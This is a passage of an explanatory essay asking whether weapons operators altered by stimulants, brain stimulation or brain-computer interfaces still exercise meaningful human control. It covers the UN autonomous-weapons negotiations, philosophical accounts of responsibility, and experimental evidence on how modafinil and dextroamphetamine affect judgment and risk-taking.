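# Do decisions by drugged, brain-stimulated or brain-interfaced operators count as meaningful human control?

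## What is meaningful human control, and who is an augmented operator?

Meaningful human control is enough human involvement in a use of force for the force to be lawful and for someone to be accountable for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human involvement. Governments, campaigners and the Red Cross use this phrase or a similar one, but they have never agreed on a definition. They argue mostly about how much the machine may do by itself and how closely a person must watch it. They tend to assume that this person is awake, clear-headed and making their own decisions.

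An augmented operator is a person who controls or supervises weapons while a drug, brain stimulation or a brain interface alters their cognition. Air forces give pilots stimulants on long missions. Military laboratories have passed weak electric currents through volunteers' heads to keep them attentive, and engineers are building headsets that read brain activity and change what the wearer sees. It is an open question whether an augmented operator's decisions provide the human control that many states want to preserve.

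### The phrase and its American rival

Article 36, a small British campaign group, put "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. The British government had been telling Parliament that its weapons would always stay under human control, and the group wanted to know what kind of control ministers had in mind. (The group took its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The campaign group and the legal review are easy to confuse.)

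In a 2016 briefing, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff explained that the word "meaningful" rules out both a machine that applies force with no human control and a person who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what he is doing. That person has full physical control of the weapon, but his control isn't meaningful because he lacks understanding. The concept has therefore covered the operator's mind from the start.

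Article 36 has kept to that position. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) backed a draft clause that would have counted weapons as autonomous if they needed only nominal human input after activation. The group added that states must not permit any weapon "or practice in the use of force" that lacks meaningful human control. Handing out pills before a strike is plainly a practice, even though a pill is not a weapon.

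The United States prefers a different standard: since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and American diplomats have argued in the UN talks that no single level suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise judgment once, in deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own target, without controlling it afterwards. The American standard therefore allows looser control of the machine, but it is arguably stricter about the person's mental state, because judgment is a mental act, while a person can exert control with his hands alone.

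Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), held that the content of the requirement matters more than the term. That is sensible for an ordinary operator, but an augmented operator can have control that isn't meaningful, because he may control the weapon perfectly while a device shapes the judgment he acts on.

### In, on and out of the loop

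Soldiers and engineers describe the human's role in simpler terms. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon doesn't fire until he acts, as when a drone crew picks a target on the screen and releases the missile. He is *on the loop* when the weapon acts by itself while he watches and can stop it, as with the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery engaging incoming missiles in automatic mode. He is *out of the loop* when the weapon needs nobody after its release, as with the American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War, which lay anchored on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine by sound.

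These terms specify where a person stands in the sequence, regardless of the person's condition. A pilot in the twentieth hour of a mission, awake only because of a stimulant, is as much in the loop as a rested one. The position on the loop is the most fragile of the three, since the supervisor has to notice a problem within seconds after hours in which nothing happened. Militaries find drugs and attention-monitoring headsets attractive for exactly that job.

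### What states have agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, has done most of the drafting. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

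The clause on human control weakened during drafting. The November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It adds that states "should" ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, and that those responsible limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements and can deactivate the weapon in time. Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not make clear that weapons lacking such control should be banned.

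The final report, which the experts adopted on 4 September 2026, replaced the older phrase "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The change of order was one of the most contested points of the last session. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, traced the older phrase to a distinction that Pakistan's delegation had drawn a year before. On Pakistan's account, human judgment means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken the feasible steps to reduce it. Human control means the power to act on those answers by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. Pakistan and Portugal wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. In the new order it applies only to "judgment", which leaves room to argue that a machine may exercise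 the control.

한겨레21 also compared the final report with the June draft and found that much of the surrounding detail had been removed, including the cap on autonomous engagements and the requirement that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Only weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed both the control measures and the predictability requirements among the elements that states had to keep.

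The remaining wording does not bind states very tightly. Türkiye's delegate said on the closing day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control. A week later, Russia's delegate similarly said that human control is important and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of it, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* series.

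The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other states blocked one under the consensus rule, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating it. The 128 parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

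More tellingly for augmented operators, the December 2025 draft had no provision on the operator's own mental condition. Its provisions about people were that states should train operators, give them understandable interfaces, and counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount contrary evidence. The definition in the September report also omits the operator's mental condition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes that definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system is one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon that cannot fire until its operator approves each shot falls outside the definition, and therefore outside the control clause, even if the operator was drugged or was prompted to approve.

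### The rules an operator has to apply

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, still covers such a weapon and imposes three duties in every attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* require those who plan or carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful method, or calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

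All three presuppose somebody who perceives, expects and weighs. Proportionality is the clearest case, because it compares two expectations, and someone must hold an expectation before anyone can test whether it was reasonable. An exchange in Geneva illustrates this, although it did not concern drugs. The June draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. Israel's delegation, 한겨레21 reported, objected that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before the attack, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Austria replied that the clause only restated existing duties, but the final report omitted it. If Israel's reading is right, much depends on the quality of one human assessment, so anything that alters the assessor's alertness, confidence or appetite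 for risk matters more.

### Three ways to alter an operator

Under the definition above, a gunner who has drunk a strong coffee is augmented. The hard cases differ from coffee in how strong the alteration is, who chose it, and how much of it the person can notice.

**Drugs** are the oldest method and the only one in routine service. Militaries give aircrew stimulants, which the crews call "go pills", to counter fatigue. The US Air Force used dextroamphetamine but had switched to modafinil by 2012. Modafinil is a prescription medicine for narcolepsy that promotes wakefulness, largely by blocking the reabsorption of dopamine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. Once a pilot has swallowed the tablet, nobody can reduce the dose. The drug circulates through the whole brain, and about half of it is still in the body twelve hours later. But the pilot knows he took it and can allow for its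 effects, as he would for tiredness.

**Open-loop stimulation** applies electric current or magnetic pulses to the brain at a strength and timing set in advance. In the most common technique, transcranial direct current stimulation, an experimenter places electrodes on the scalp and runs one or two milliamperes between them, often for twenty or thirty minutes. The current is too weak to make brain cells fire, but it shifts their resting voltage a little, so they respond more or less readily to the signals they receive. Transcranial magnetic stimulation is stronger. A coil against the head emits brief magnetic pulses that induce a current in the tissue underneath and make cells fire. Both techniques are called "open-loop" because the equipment doesn't adjust to what the brain is doing. Military use is at the trial stage, and no armed force has announced that it issues stimulators to crews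 on operations. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested direct current stimulation on people doing long watch-keeping and multitasking exercises, and American special operations units have tried out a commercial headset.

**Closed-loop interfaces** respond to the operator. Sensors pick up signals from the brain or body, most often by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Software trained on earlier recordings then estimates the operator's state, such as whether he is overloaded or drifting off. In response, the system sounds an alert, removes clutter from the display, takes over a task, or turns stimulation up or down. The sensors register the effect on the operator, and the cycle repeats.

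Sensing is further along than the rest of this. Researchers have recorded EEG from pilots in simulators and in real aircraft, and monitoring of aircrew is at the trial stage. A monitor that only stores data for a doctor to read later does not close the loop. Researchers have closed it mainly in simulators. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory did so with people handling several simulated drones. A neural network estimated each person's workload from physiological signals and triggered assistance when the load was high. Performance improved, and by more than when the same assistance arrived at random moments.

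Some brain-computer interfaces also carry commands. An active interface acts on a command the user forms deliberately, such as an imagined hand movement. A reactive interface acts on the brain's automatic response to something the user sees, which can come before the user is aware of seeing it. In 2015 the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, disclosed that a paralysed woman with electrodes implanted in her brain had flown a fighter jet in a simulator. DARPA later funded work on headsets that might let healthy soldiers control drones similarly without surgery, and Australian Army soldiers have steered a four-legged robot with brain signals. As far as any military has made public, firing a weapon this way is still a proposal.

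The three methods differ most in when they alter the operator relative to the decision. The operator takes a pill hours before deciding. A stimulator may run throughout, at settings the operator could in principle know. A closed-loop interface can intervene in the middle of a decision, in response to a brain state the operator has not noticed, and can change which facts he sees.

### Four questions

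Suppose an officer supervises an air-defence battery through a closed-loop headset. When radar tracks crowd the screen, the software classifies him as overloaded and fades the tracks it rates as unimportant. One of the faded tracks contains signs that the battery is about to fire on an airliner misidentified as a missile. He sees nothing wrong and lets the launch go ahead.

Asking whether a human was in control involves four different questions, and their answers may differ.

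1. Could the operator steer the outcome? He could: the abort switch worked, and the battery would have obeyed it.
2. Was the judgment his? That is much less clear, since the headset settled which evidence reached him and he had no part in the choice.
3. Can he be held responsible? The answer may depend on whether he volunteered for the headset or wore it under orders, and on what his superiors had told him about the filtering.
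4. Has the state met its legal duties? It may have failed in them by fielding the headset without adequate testing, even if the officer is blameless. It may also have met every one of them and still have put an operator in front of a screen on which he could not have recognised the airliner.

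## What must be true of the operator's mind for control to be meaningful?

An imaginary case makes it easier to see what each account of meaningful human control requires of the person, as opposed to the machine.

An operator is supervising five armed drones. The number matches real plans: the political scientist Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes an American scheme in which one fighter pilot manages up to five. Software identifies a pickup truck as carrying a mortar crew. The operator has 40 seconds to approve or refuse a strike, after which the truck will be among houses. On another drone's feed, a bus has stopped near the truck and passengers are getting off. He approves the strike. The case comes in four versions:

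- Unaided: he has been awake for 22 hours and has taken nothing.
- Modafinil: he has been awake just as long, and swallowed a tablet five hours ago.
- Preset stimulation: equally short of sleep, he wears scalp electrodes set to a fixed current.
- Closed-loop headset: equally short of sleep, he wears a headset that has classified him as overloaded and dimmed the feed showing the bus.

In every version the buttons work and the drone obeys, so he can steer the outcome. The accounts differ over what else he needs.

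### Information, time and a working switch

Diplomats' and engineers' lists of requirements for meaningful human control mostly name things to give the operator. Article 36's original 2013 list, reproduced in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, had three elements: contextual information about the target and the likely effects, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO (2023), added enough time and situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is going on around the weapon. Afina (2019) insisted in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* that users of brain interfaces must have an unconditional power to override them. Authority belongs on the list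 too, because an abort switch is of little use to someone who needs a superior's permission to press it.

If 40 seconds is enough time, the operators have all of this, except the man in the headset, who is missing a piece of information. Whether it is enough depends on the operator's state. A rested person may have time to check the other feeds, while someone 22 hours awake may spend half of it rereading the alert. "Sufficient time" has no definite meaning unless we specify how quick and clear-headed the operator is, and the lists leave that out. Afina did ask how far human users could be trusted with their own judgment, but left the question for future negotiations.

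Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, came closer to requiring that the operator be mentally fit. They argued that a person who fires whenever a computer prompts him lacks meaningful control because he acts "without cognitive clarity or awareness". An operator falling asleep at his console also lacks clarity, and a stimulant might restore it. But they didn't define clarity, and they were concerned with the computer's prompting rather than the operator's sleepiness. An operator whom a drug had made alert but overconfident would probably meet their condition.

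Van Diggelen and colleagues propose a more usable idea, moral ability. In laboratory trials, evaluators check whether the decision-maker had the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and to understand the moral complications. The test doesn't depend on the cause of a failure. If an operator overlooks the bus, he lacked situation awareness, whether the reason was a lost night's sleep, a pill or a dimmed screen. The test might still miss a change in how he weighs what he has seen.

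The same researchers give the firmest verdict on the headset. Their definition requires humans to make all the moral decisions and machines to make none, which excludes "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome", such as dimming the feed with the bus. Read literally, the clause also excludes the software's alert about the truck, yet elsewhere in the same chapter they allow machines to help people with risk predictions and estimates of collateral damage. They did not distinguish between informing a decision and steering it, which the definition needs to do.

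### The commander's awareness

The legal scholar Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to merge the competing lists. He collected what states, organisations and academics wrote about control between 2013 and 2021, looked for common elements, and arranged them to follow the steps of a military decision.

*Awareness*, which comes first, means understanding the weapon, the environment, and how the two will interact. *Weaponeering* is the choice of whether to use this weapon. *Context control* covers the restrictions on its use, such as limits on targets, area and duration, and possibly a live link that lets someone supervise the weapon and intervene. Awareness and context control together produce *predictability*. *Accountability* follows from the rest, because a commander who understood the weapon and chose to use it cannot claim ignorance.

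Kwik is describing the mind of the "deployer", the officer who decides to send the weapon out. He considers the operator only where there is a live link, and his sources disagree on whether control requires one. If there is a link, the operator must have the interface, information and time to make an informed decision. Kwik also says a supervisor can have formal control without real control if he doesn't understand the system, trusts it too much, or doesn't know enough about the situation. Exhaustion or a drug could contribute to the last two, but the model doesn't include fitness as a condition.

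In the 40-second case, the first person to examine is the colonel who launched the drones. If she knew the weapon well and confined it to a sensible area, much of the control was in place before the alert appeared. If she was relying on the operator as a safeguard, she also needed to know his condition. This goes beyond Kwik, whose awareness of interactions concerns how a weapon reacts to things like wind and enemy countermeasures, but it is a natural extension when a human's approval is part of how the weapon works.

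Kwik also observes that a commander can make up for poor understanding by tightening the restrictions. A colonel who does not know how a stimulated operator performs in his 22nd hour could send the drones only over empty desert. This would reduce the danger to civilians, and her decision would be a real exercise of control, but it would not affect whether the operator's judgment was his own.

### Responsiveness to reasons, and whose reasons

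Philosophers have said more about the mind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them among the philosophers who deny that this control includes the freedom to have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza looked at the process, or "mechanism", that actually produced the act, and set two conditions on it.

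The mechanism must be *moderately reasons-responsive*. It must enable the person to recognise strong reasons to act or refrain, and to comply with them, over a reasonably wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who knows he should go into the street to help someone, but cannot make himself leave the house, fails this condition. Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter test for recognising reasons than for acting on them. A person must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but one imaginable situation in which he would act on a sufficient reason is enough to show that he can. The condition is therefore fairly easy to meet. A sleepless operator who would have held fire if a colleague had shouted about the bus has shown that he can act on a reason, though perhaps not that he can recognise one unprompted.

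Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take several excuses from this theory, including potent drugs, if the person is not to blame for being under their influence, and direct manipulation of the brain. On this theory, a drug excuses someone only because it makes them less able to respond to reasons. These excuses therefore apply to the operators on modafinil or under stimulation only if the drug or stimulation left them less able to notice the bus and refuse because of it.

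Fischer and Ravizza also require *ownership*, meaning that the mechanism must be the agent's own. He makes it his own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means seeing that his decisions affect the world, seeing that others may praise or blame him for the effects, and having evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion may respond to reasons quite well, but he has grounds to disown the process that makes him do so. An operator who took modafinil after a proper briefing resembles the coin-tosser. The man in the headset is closer to the victim of persuasion if nobody told him that it hides feeds. If he was told, the case is harder, because he accepted filtering in general but not the loss of the bus.

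Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extended the mechanism to include machines. Under their *tracking* condition, the whole decision-making system, including its operators and interfaces, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They took this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it depends on what would have happened in different circumstances. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs without error, but it did so by detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

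An operator who approves whatever the software highlights is in the same position. He is right only as long as the software is right. To satisfy tracking, he must also be disposed to refuse when a bus pulls up, so a record of lawful strikes proves little unless it also includes cases where he correctly refused. The headset fails this test most clearly, because with the feed dimmed the operator approves whether or not there is a bus.

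The reasons that the system tracks need not be the operator's. They may be those of designers, commanders or legislators, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has control of it, and is therefore culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter reading, in which the reasons that matter are those that really count for or against the act, rather than whatever moves the person in charge. On that reading, a system can follow someone's immediate reasons but fail to follow his more distant ones. If a stimulant has made the operator reckless, a drone that acts on his approval follows his present reasons but breaks the rules of engagement that he would endorse after a night's sleep.

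The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and that others may hold him responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink. If someone slipped a drug into his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead. By the same reasoning, responsibility for a strike may trace back to the operator if he freely chose to take modafinil, but if he made the strike through a compulsory headset, it may trace back to whoever ordered him to wear it.

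The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. A headset could produce such a gap if its engineers know how often it hides something important, the operator knows he will be held responsible for the strike, and nobody is in a position to know both.

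Tracing omits Fischer and Ravizza's original requirement that the process be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask whether some human along the chain understands the process and answers for it. This makes sense for a machine, but with an augmented operator, a well-informed commander can satisfy the condition even when the operator's judgment is not his own. They partly make up for this by requiring users to check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers to make that check possible, but users can't check this properly if a headset conceals what it has dimmed.

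Neither condition has a threshold that a flight surgeon could apply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues noted in *Meaningful human control* (2021) that nobody had yet specified the general properties that would help designers put tracking and tracing into practice in different settings.

### The argument that augmentation defeats control

The case against augmented operators can be set out in five steps:

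1. Control over a strike is meaningful only if the decision comes from the operator's own capacity to respond to reasons.
2. Drugs, stimulation and brain interfaces alter that capacity, or alter which reasons reach it.
3. The operator cannot fully detect or correct the alteration while he is deciding.
4. A decision that comes from a capacity altered in this way is not the operator's own.
5. So an augmented operator's decision does not provide meaningful control.

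Most of the support for this argument concerns interfaces. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, raises the possibility that machine inputs will be subconscious and that the operator will no longer be able to tell them from his own thoughts. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, fears that closed-loop interfaces may weaken their users' autonomy and shift their reasoning toward an algorithm's. Enemark goes furthest, imagining a pilot who receives a drone's data directly in his brain and comes to feel at one with its software, until the idea of overriding it no longer makes sense to him. These are predictions about equipment that no air force is known to have, and Enemark calls his scenario hypothetical. He also discusses drugs, citing the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, who argued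 that some performance enhancers could cause dissociation, a state in which a soldier is not fully aware of what he is doing.

The fourth step is the weak one, because fear, hunger and years of training also alter how people respond to reasons, often without their noticing. If an undetected alteration were enough to make a decision somebody else's, the unaided operator would have no meaningful control after 22 hours awake, and neither would most soldiers in combat. The argument needs the narrower premise that the augmentation either makes the operator less responsive to reasons or replaces his own selection of the evidence with someone else's. Experiments would then have to establish whether the tablet or the electrodes make him less responsive. The headset replaces his selection of the evidence even if he responds perfectly well to everything it shows him.

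### The argument that augmentation restores it

Defenders of augmentation can reply with an argument of their own:

1. Control requires the capacity to notice the relevant facts, weigh them and act on them in the time available.
2. Exhaustion and overload reduce that capacity.
3. Some forms of augmentation give part of it back.
4. So an augmented operator can have more control than the same operator unaided.

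*Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion* uses the name "capacitarianism" for the common view that responsibility depends on mental capacity, which is why adults have more responsibility than children or people with dementia. If that view is right, enhancing someone's capacity might also increase their responsibility. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* examines this inference in criminal law. In a study that bears on overload, van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers through a virtual-reality mission with robots. Several of the soldiers said that control was important, but that they did not want it if it meant a higher workload, such as having to approve many of the robot's activities. Requiring more approvals is the obvious way to increase human control, but it leaves operators less attention for each one.

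Enemark opposes brain interfaces but accepts that fast drone warfare could exceed the limits of human cognition. He quotes researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, who predicted in 2020 that interfaces could become the only way to keep humans effectively engaged in wartime decisions at machine speed. Afina likewise thought an interface with a built-in override might give people more control over urgent decisions, such as how to respond to incoming missiles.

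This argument is sound as far as it goes, but its third step has to hold for the capacity the task requires. A tablet that keeps the operator awake may do nothing for his judgment, and Enemark points out that supervising several drones takes much more than sustained alertness. The conclusion is also only comparative, since an operator can have more control than an exhausted one and still have too little. The gain may not last either. UNIDIR notes that faster exchange between people and machines might reduce the time left for human thought, and a commander who learns that his augmented crews work faster may well cut the 40 seconds to 20.

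Both arguments can be partly right, because one is most convincing about whose judgment it was and the other about how capable the operator was. A headset might improve an operator's performance on every test, yet he might still be approving strikes based on evidence that someone else picked.

### Rested, tired or replaced

Whether augmentation raises or lowers control depends on what the operator is compared with. An operator on modafinil may look worse than a rested colleague but better than he would without the drug. An air force that issues go pills will naturally prefer the comparison with a tired pilot, which is sometimes fair, because a crew ten hours from base with nobody to relieve them cannot become rested. But the air force usually decided how long the mission would be and how many crews to keep. If it could have sent a fresh crew, it caused the exhaustion, and comparing the pilot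 with a tired one makes the drug look better than it should. As with the drunk driver, we have to look back to when somebody had a choice, and here that person may be whoever wrote the roster.

Others compare the augmented operator with the machine that would replace him. The machine might make fewer mistakes, which matters a great deal to the civilians at risk and to the state's duty to spare them. But a lower error rate does not show that a human is in control, let alone that the control is meaningful.

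Replacing the operator does not always reduce human control, either. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that shoots down missiles, can fire autonomously. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that navies use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. People made the moral decisions in advance, with time to think. A half-asleep sailor with a veto would add little to that control, and might mainly be there to take the blame. The drones over the road are different, because nobody could have decided in advance how to respond to a bus that had not yet arrived. Removing the operator would remove the one person who might have responded to it.

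Comparisons with a tired pilot or a machine can help a commander choose among the available options, but they can't show that the best option is good enough. Calling control "meaningful" implies that it meets a threshold, which has to be set by a fixed standard. A reasonable standard is the performance of rested, trained and unaided operators with the same screens and the same 40 seconds. That standard is provisional, because if those operators usually fail to spot the bus too, 40 seconds is too short for anyone's control to be meaningful.

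## How do stimulants and brain stimulation change judgment, risk-taking and confidence?

The drone operators on modafinil or under preset brain stimulation have meaningful control over the strike only if they can still notice the bus and hold fire because of it. Experiments show fairly clearly that stimulants keep exhausted people awake and quick. The evidence that stimulants restore good decision-making is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that modafinil makes people overrate themselves. The results for brain stimulation are too inconsistent for a firm conclusion.

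The evidence on how modafinil and dextroamphetamine affect decisions comes from flight simulators, gambling games and puzzles. No published experiment appears to have tested how people on these drugs decide whether to use lethal force.

### How the drugs act

Dextroamphetamine and modafinil both block the reabsorption of dopamine, which supports wakefulness and motivation. They also increase the activity of noradrenaline, which raises arousal. Dextroamphetamine also makes brain cells release more dopamine. Modafinil's action is less clear. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, note that in some brain regions it also increases a chemical that excites brain cells, and in others it reduces one that inhibits them.

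A drug that raises arousal should help most when the main difficulty is staying awake and responding promptly. Researchers usually measure this ability with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a key whenever a signal appears. Judgment also requires comparing options, learning from bad results and recognising when one's own answer is unreliable. *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation* (Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues, 2009) began by noting that stimulants appeared to restore simple alertness in sleep-deprived people, but that it was unclear whether they also restored planning and decision-making.

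### Flying on stimulants

The case for go pills rests largely on flying tests. Caldwell (2003), in *Short-Term Fatigue Management*, pooled five studies with a total of 34 US Army helicopter pilots. Each pilot went through two long periods without sleep, one on a stimulant and one on a placebo, and Caldwell analysed roughly the first 40 hours of each. Four studies used 10-milligram doses of dextroamphetamine at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m. The fifth used 200-milligram doses of modafinil at 11 p.m., 3 a.m. and 7 a.m. The pilots flew set sequences of turns, climbs and descents, and a computer scored how closely they kept to the right heading, altitude and speed.

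On the placebo, their flying got much worse after 1 a.m. and was worst at 9 a.m. On the stimulants, it stayed at or above its normal standard throughout. But a safety pilot or console operator told them which heading, altitude and speed to hold, so they had very little to decide. The result shows that a stimulant helps a tired pilot carry out instructions accurately, which matters for whether he can steer the outcome, but it is little evidence of whether he would choose the right target.

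In a similar test with smaller doses, ten pilots of the F-117, an American stealth attack aircraft, took 100 milligrams of modafinil after 17, 22 and 27 hours awake. Their accuracy stayed within about 15 to 30 percent of its rested level, while without the drug it fell by as much as 60 to 100 percent. With the drug, they also rated themselves more alert and confident. Yet they could hardly feel it, and the researchers worried that this might lead crews to take extra tablets without asking a flight surgeon. A pilot who can't feel a drug working will also struggle to allow for its effects, even though he knows he took it.

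Combat data are rare. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004) covers 75 American bomber pilots who flew 94 sorties against Iraq from two airfields. Sorties from the nearer field lasted 16.9 hours, and pilots took dextroamphetamine on 97 percent of them. Sorties from the farther field lasted 35.3 hours, but pilots took the drug on only 58 percent of them, probably because they had more chance to sleep. They napped on 94 percent of the longer sorties and 13 percent of the shorter ones. Of the pilots who took the drug, 97 percent reported a benefit.

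Those figures show that experienced crews valued the drug and used it selectively, but not that they judged well. The researchers looked back at what pilots had taken and how they felt about it, and did not measure their decisions. Also, 94 sorties are too few to reveal rare disasters. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 100.

Caldwell also argued more broadly, from experience, that fatigue had contributed to many military accidents, while nobody had yet attributed one to stimulants. He was writing in May 2003, when lawyers for the American pilots who had bombed Canadian troops at Tarnak Farm in Afghanistan were arguing that stimulants had contributed to the bombing. Accident statistics would miss most failures of judgment anyway, because they wouldn't include a pilot who bombed the wrong building but landed safely.

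### Risk-taking after two nights without sleep

In *Restoration of Risk-Propensity During Sleep Deprivation*, Killgore, Grugle and colleagues (2008) tested how stimulants affect risk-taking in sleep-deprived people. They kept 54 healthy adults awake for 44 hours, then gave each one 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. Two hours later, at 5:35 a.m., the volunteers answered questionnaires about their taste for danger and played a game with a simulated balloon. Each pump earned the player money, but if the balloon burst, the player lost the money earned on it.

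Tired people on the placebo took 32 percent less risk in the balloon game than when rested, and their scores for danger-seeking fell by the same proportion. At this dose, dextroamphetamine brought risk-taking back to the rested level but no higher, with no sign of recklessness. Modafinil's effect did not differ reliably from dextroamphetamine's.

Researchers have used the Iowa Gambling Task to study whether sleep-deprived people take the right risks. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay large wins but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay small wins and make a profit. Rested people gradually learn to avoid the losing decks. In *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation*, 34 people did this when rested, but after 49.5 hours awake they drew more often from the losing decks as the game went on. *Caffeine effects on risky decision making after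 75 hours of sleep deprivation* repeated the game with 26 people at 51 and 75 hours awake, 12 of whom received 200-milligram doses of caffeine through the night. Moderate doses of caffeine do not seem to correct the problem.

Stronger stimulants did not improve people's choices either. In another experiment, 54 people played the card game after 23 hours awake and again after 46. Two hours before the second session, each took caffeine, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in the same doses as in the balloon study. All three stimulants made people less sleepy and more vigilant, but their card choices remained as poor as those of the placebo group and recovered only after a night's sleep.

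The two games give results that seem to conflict on whether sleepless people take more risks or fewer, because they test different abilities. The balloon game mostly measures how much risk a player will take, while the card game measures whether he learns from his losses. Someone can become more timid in general and still fail to notice that one deck is losing him money.

After two nights without sleep, dextroamphetamine restored people's normal boldness, but none of the stimulants restored their ability to work out which risks were bad. Together these results suggest that a weapons operator on dextroamphetamine could act boldly while still judging risks poorly. The evidence is thin, because the balloon study had only 12 to 16 people on each treatment, and groups of that size can easily miss a moderate improvement. The drone operator had also been awake for only 22 hours. Players were already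 choosing badly after 23 hours, but the researchers gave them no drugs at that point, so nobody knows whether a stimulant would have helped after a single lost night.

### Harder work and poorer choices

An air force might also give stimulants to crews who are not especially tired, to help them with a demanding task. Bowman and colleagues tested whether this works in 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35. On four days, each participant took 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, 30 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin) or a placebo, then tried to solve a set of knapsack problems.

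In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the player has to choose the most valuable collection within a weight limit. Each extra item doubles the number of possible collections, so ten items give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight is a sensible start, but it often misses the best answer. An operator dividing a few drones among many places that need watching faces the same kind of problem.

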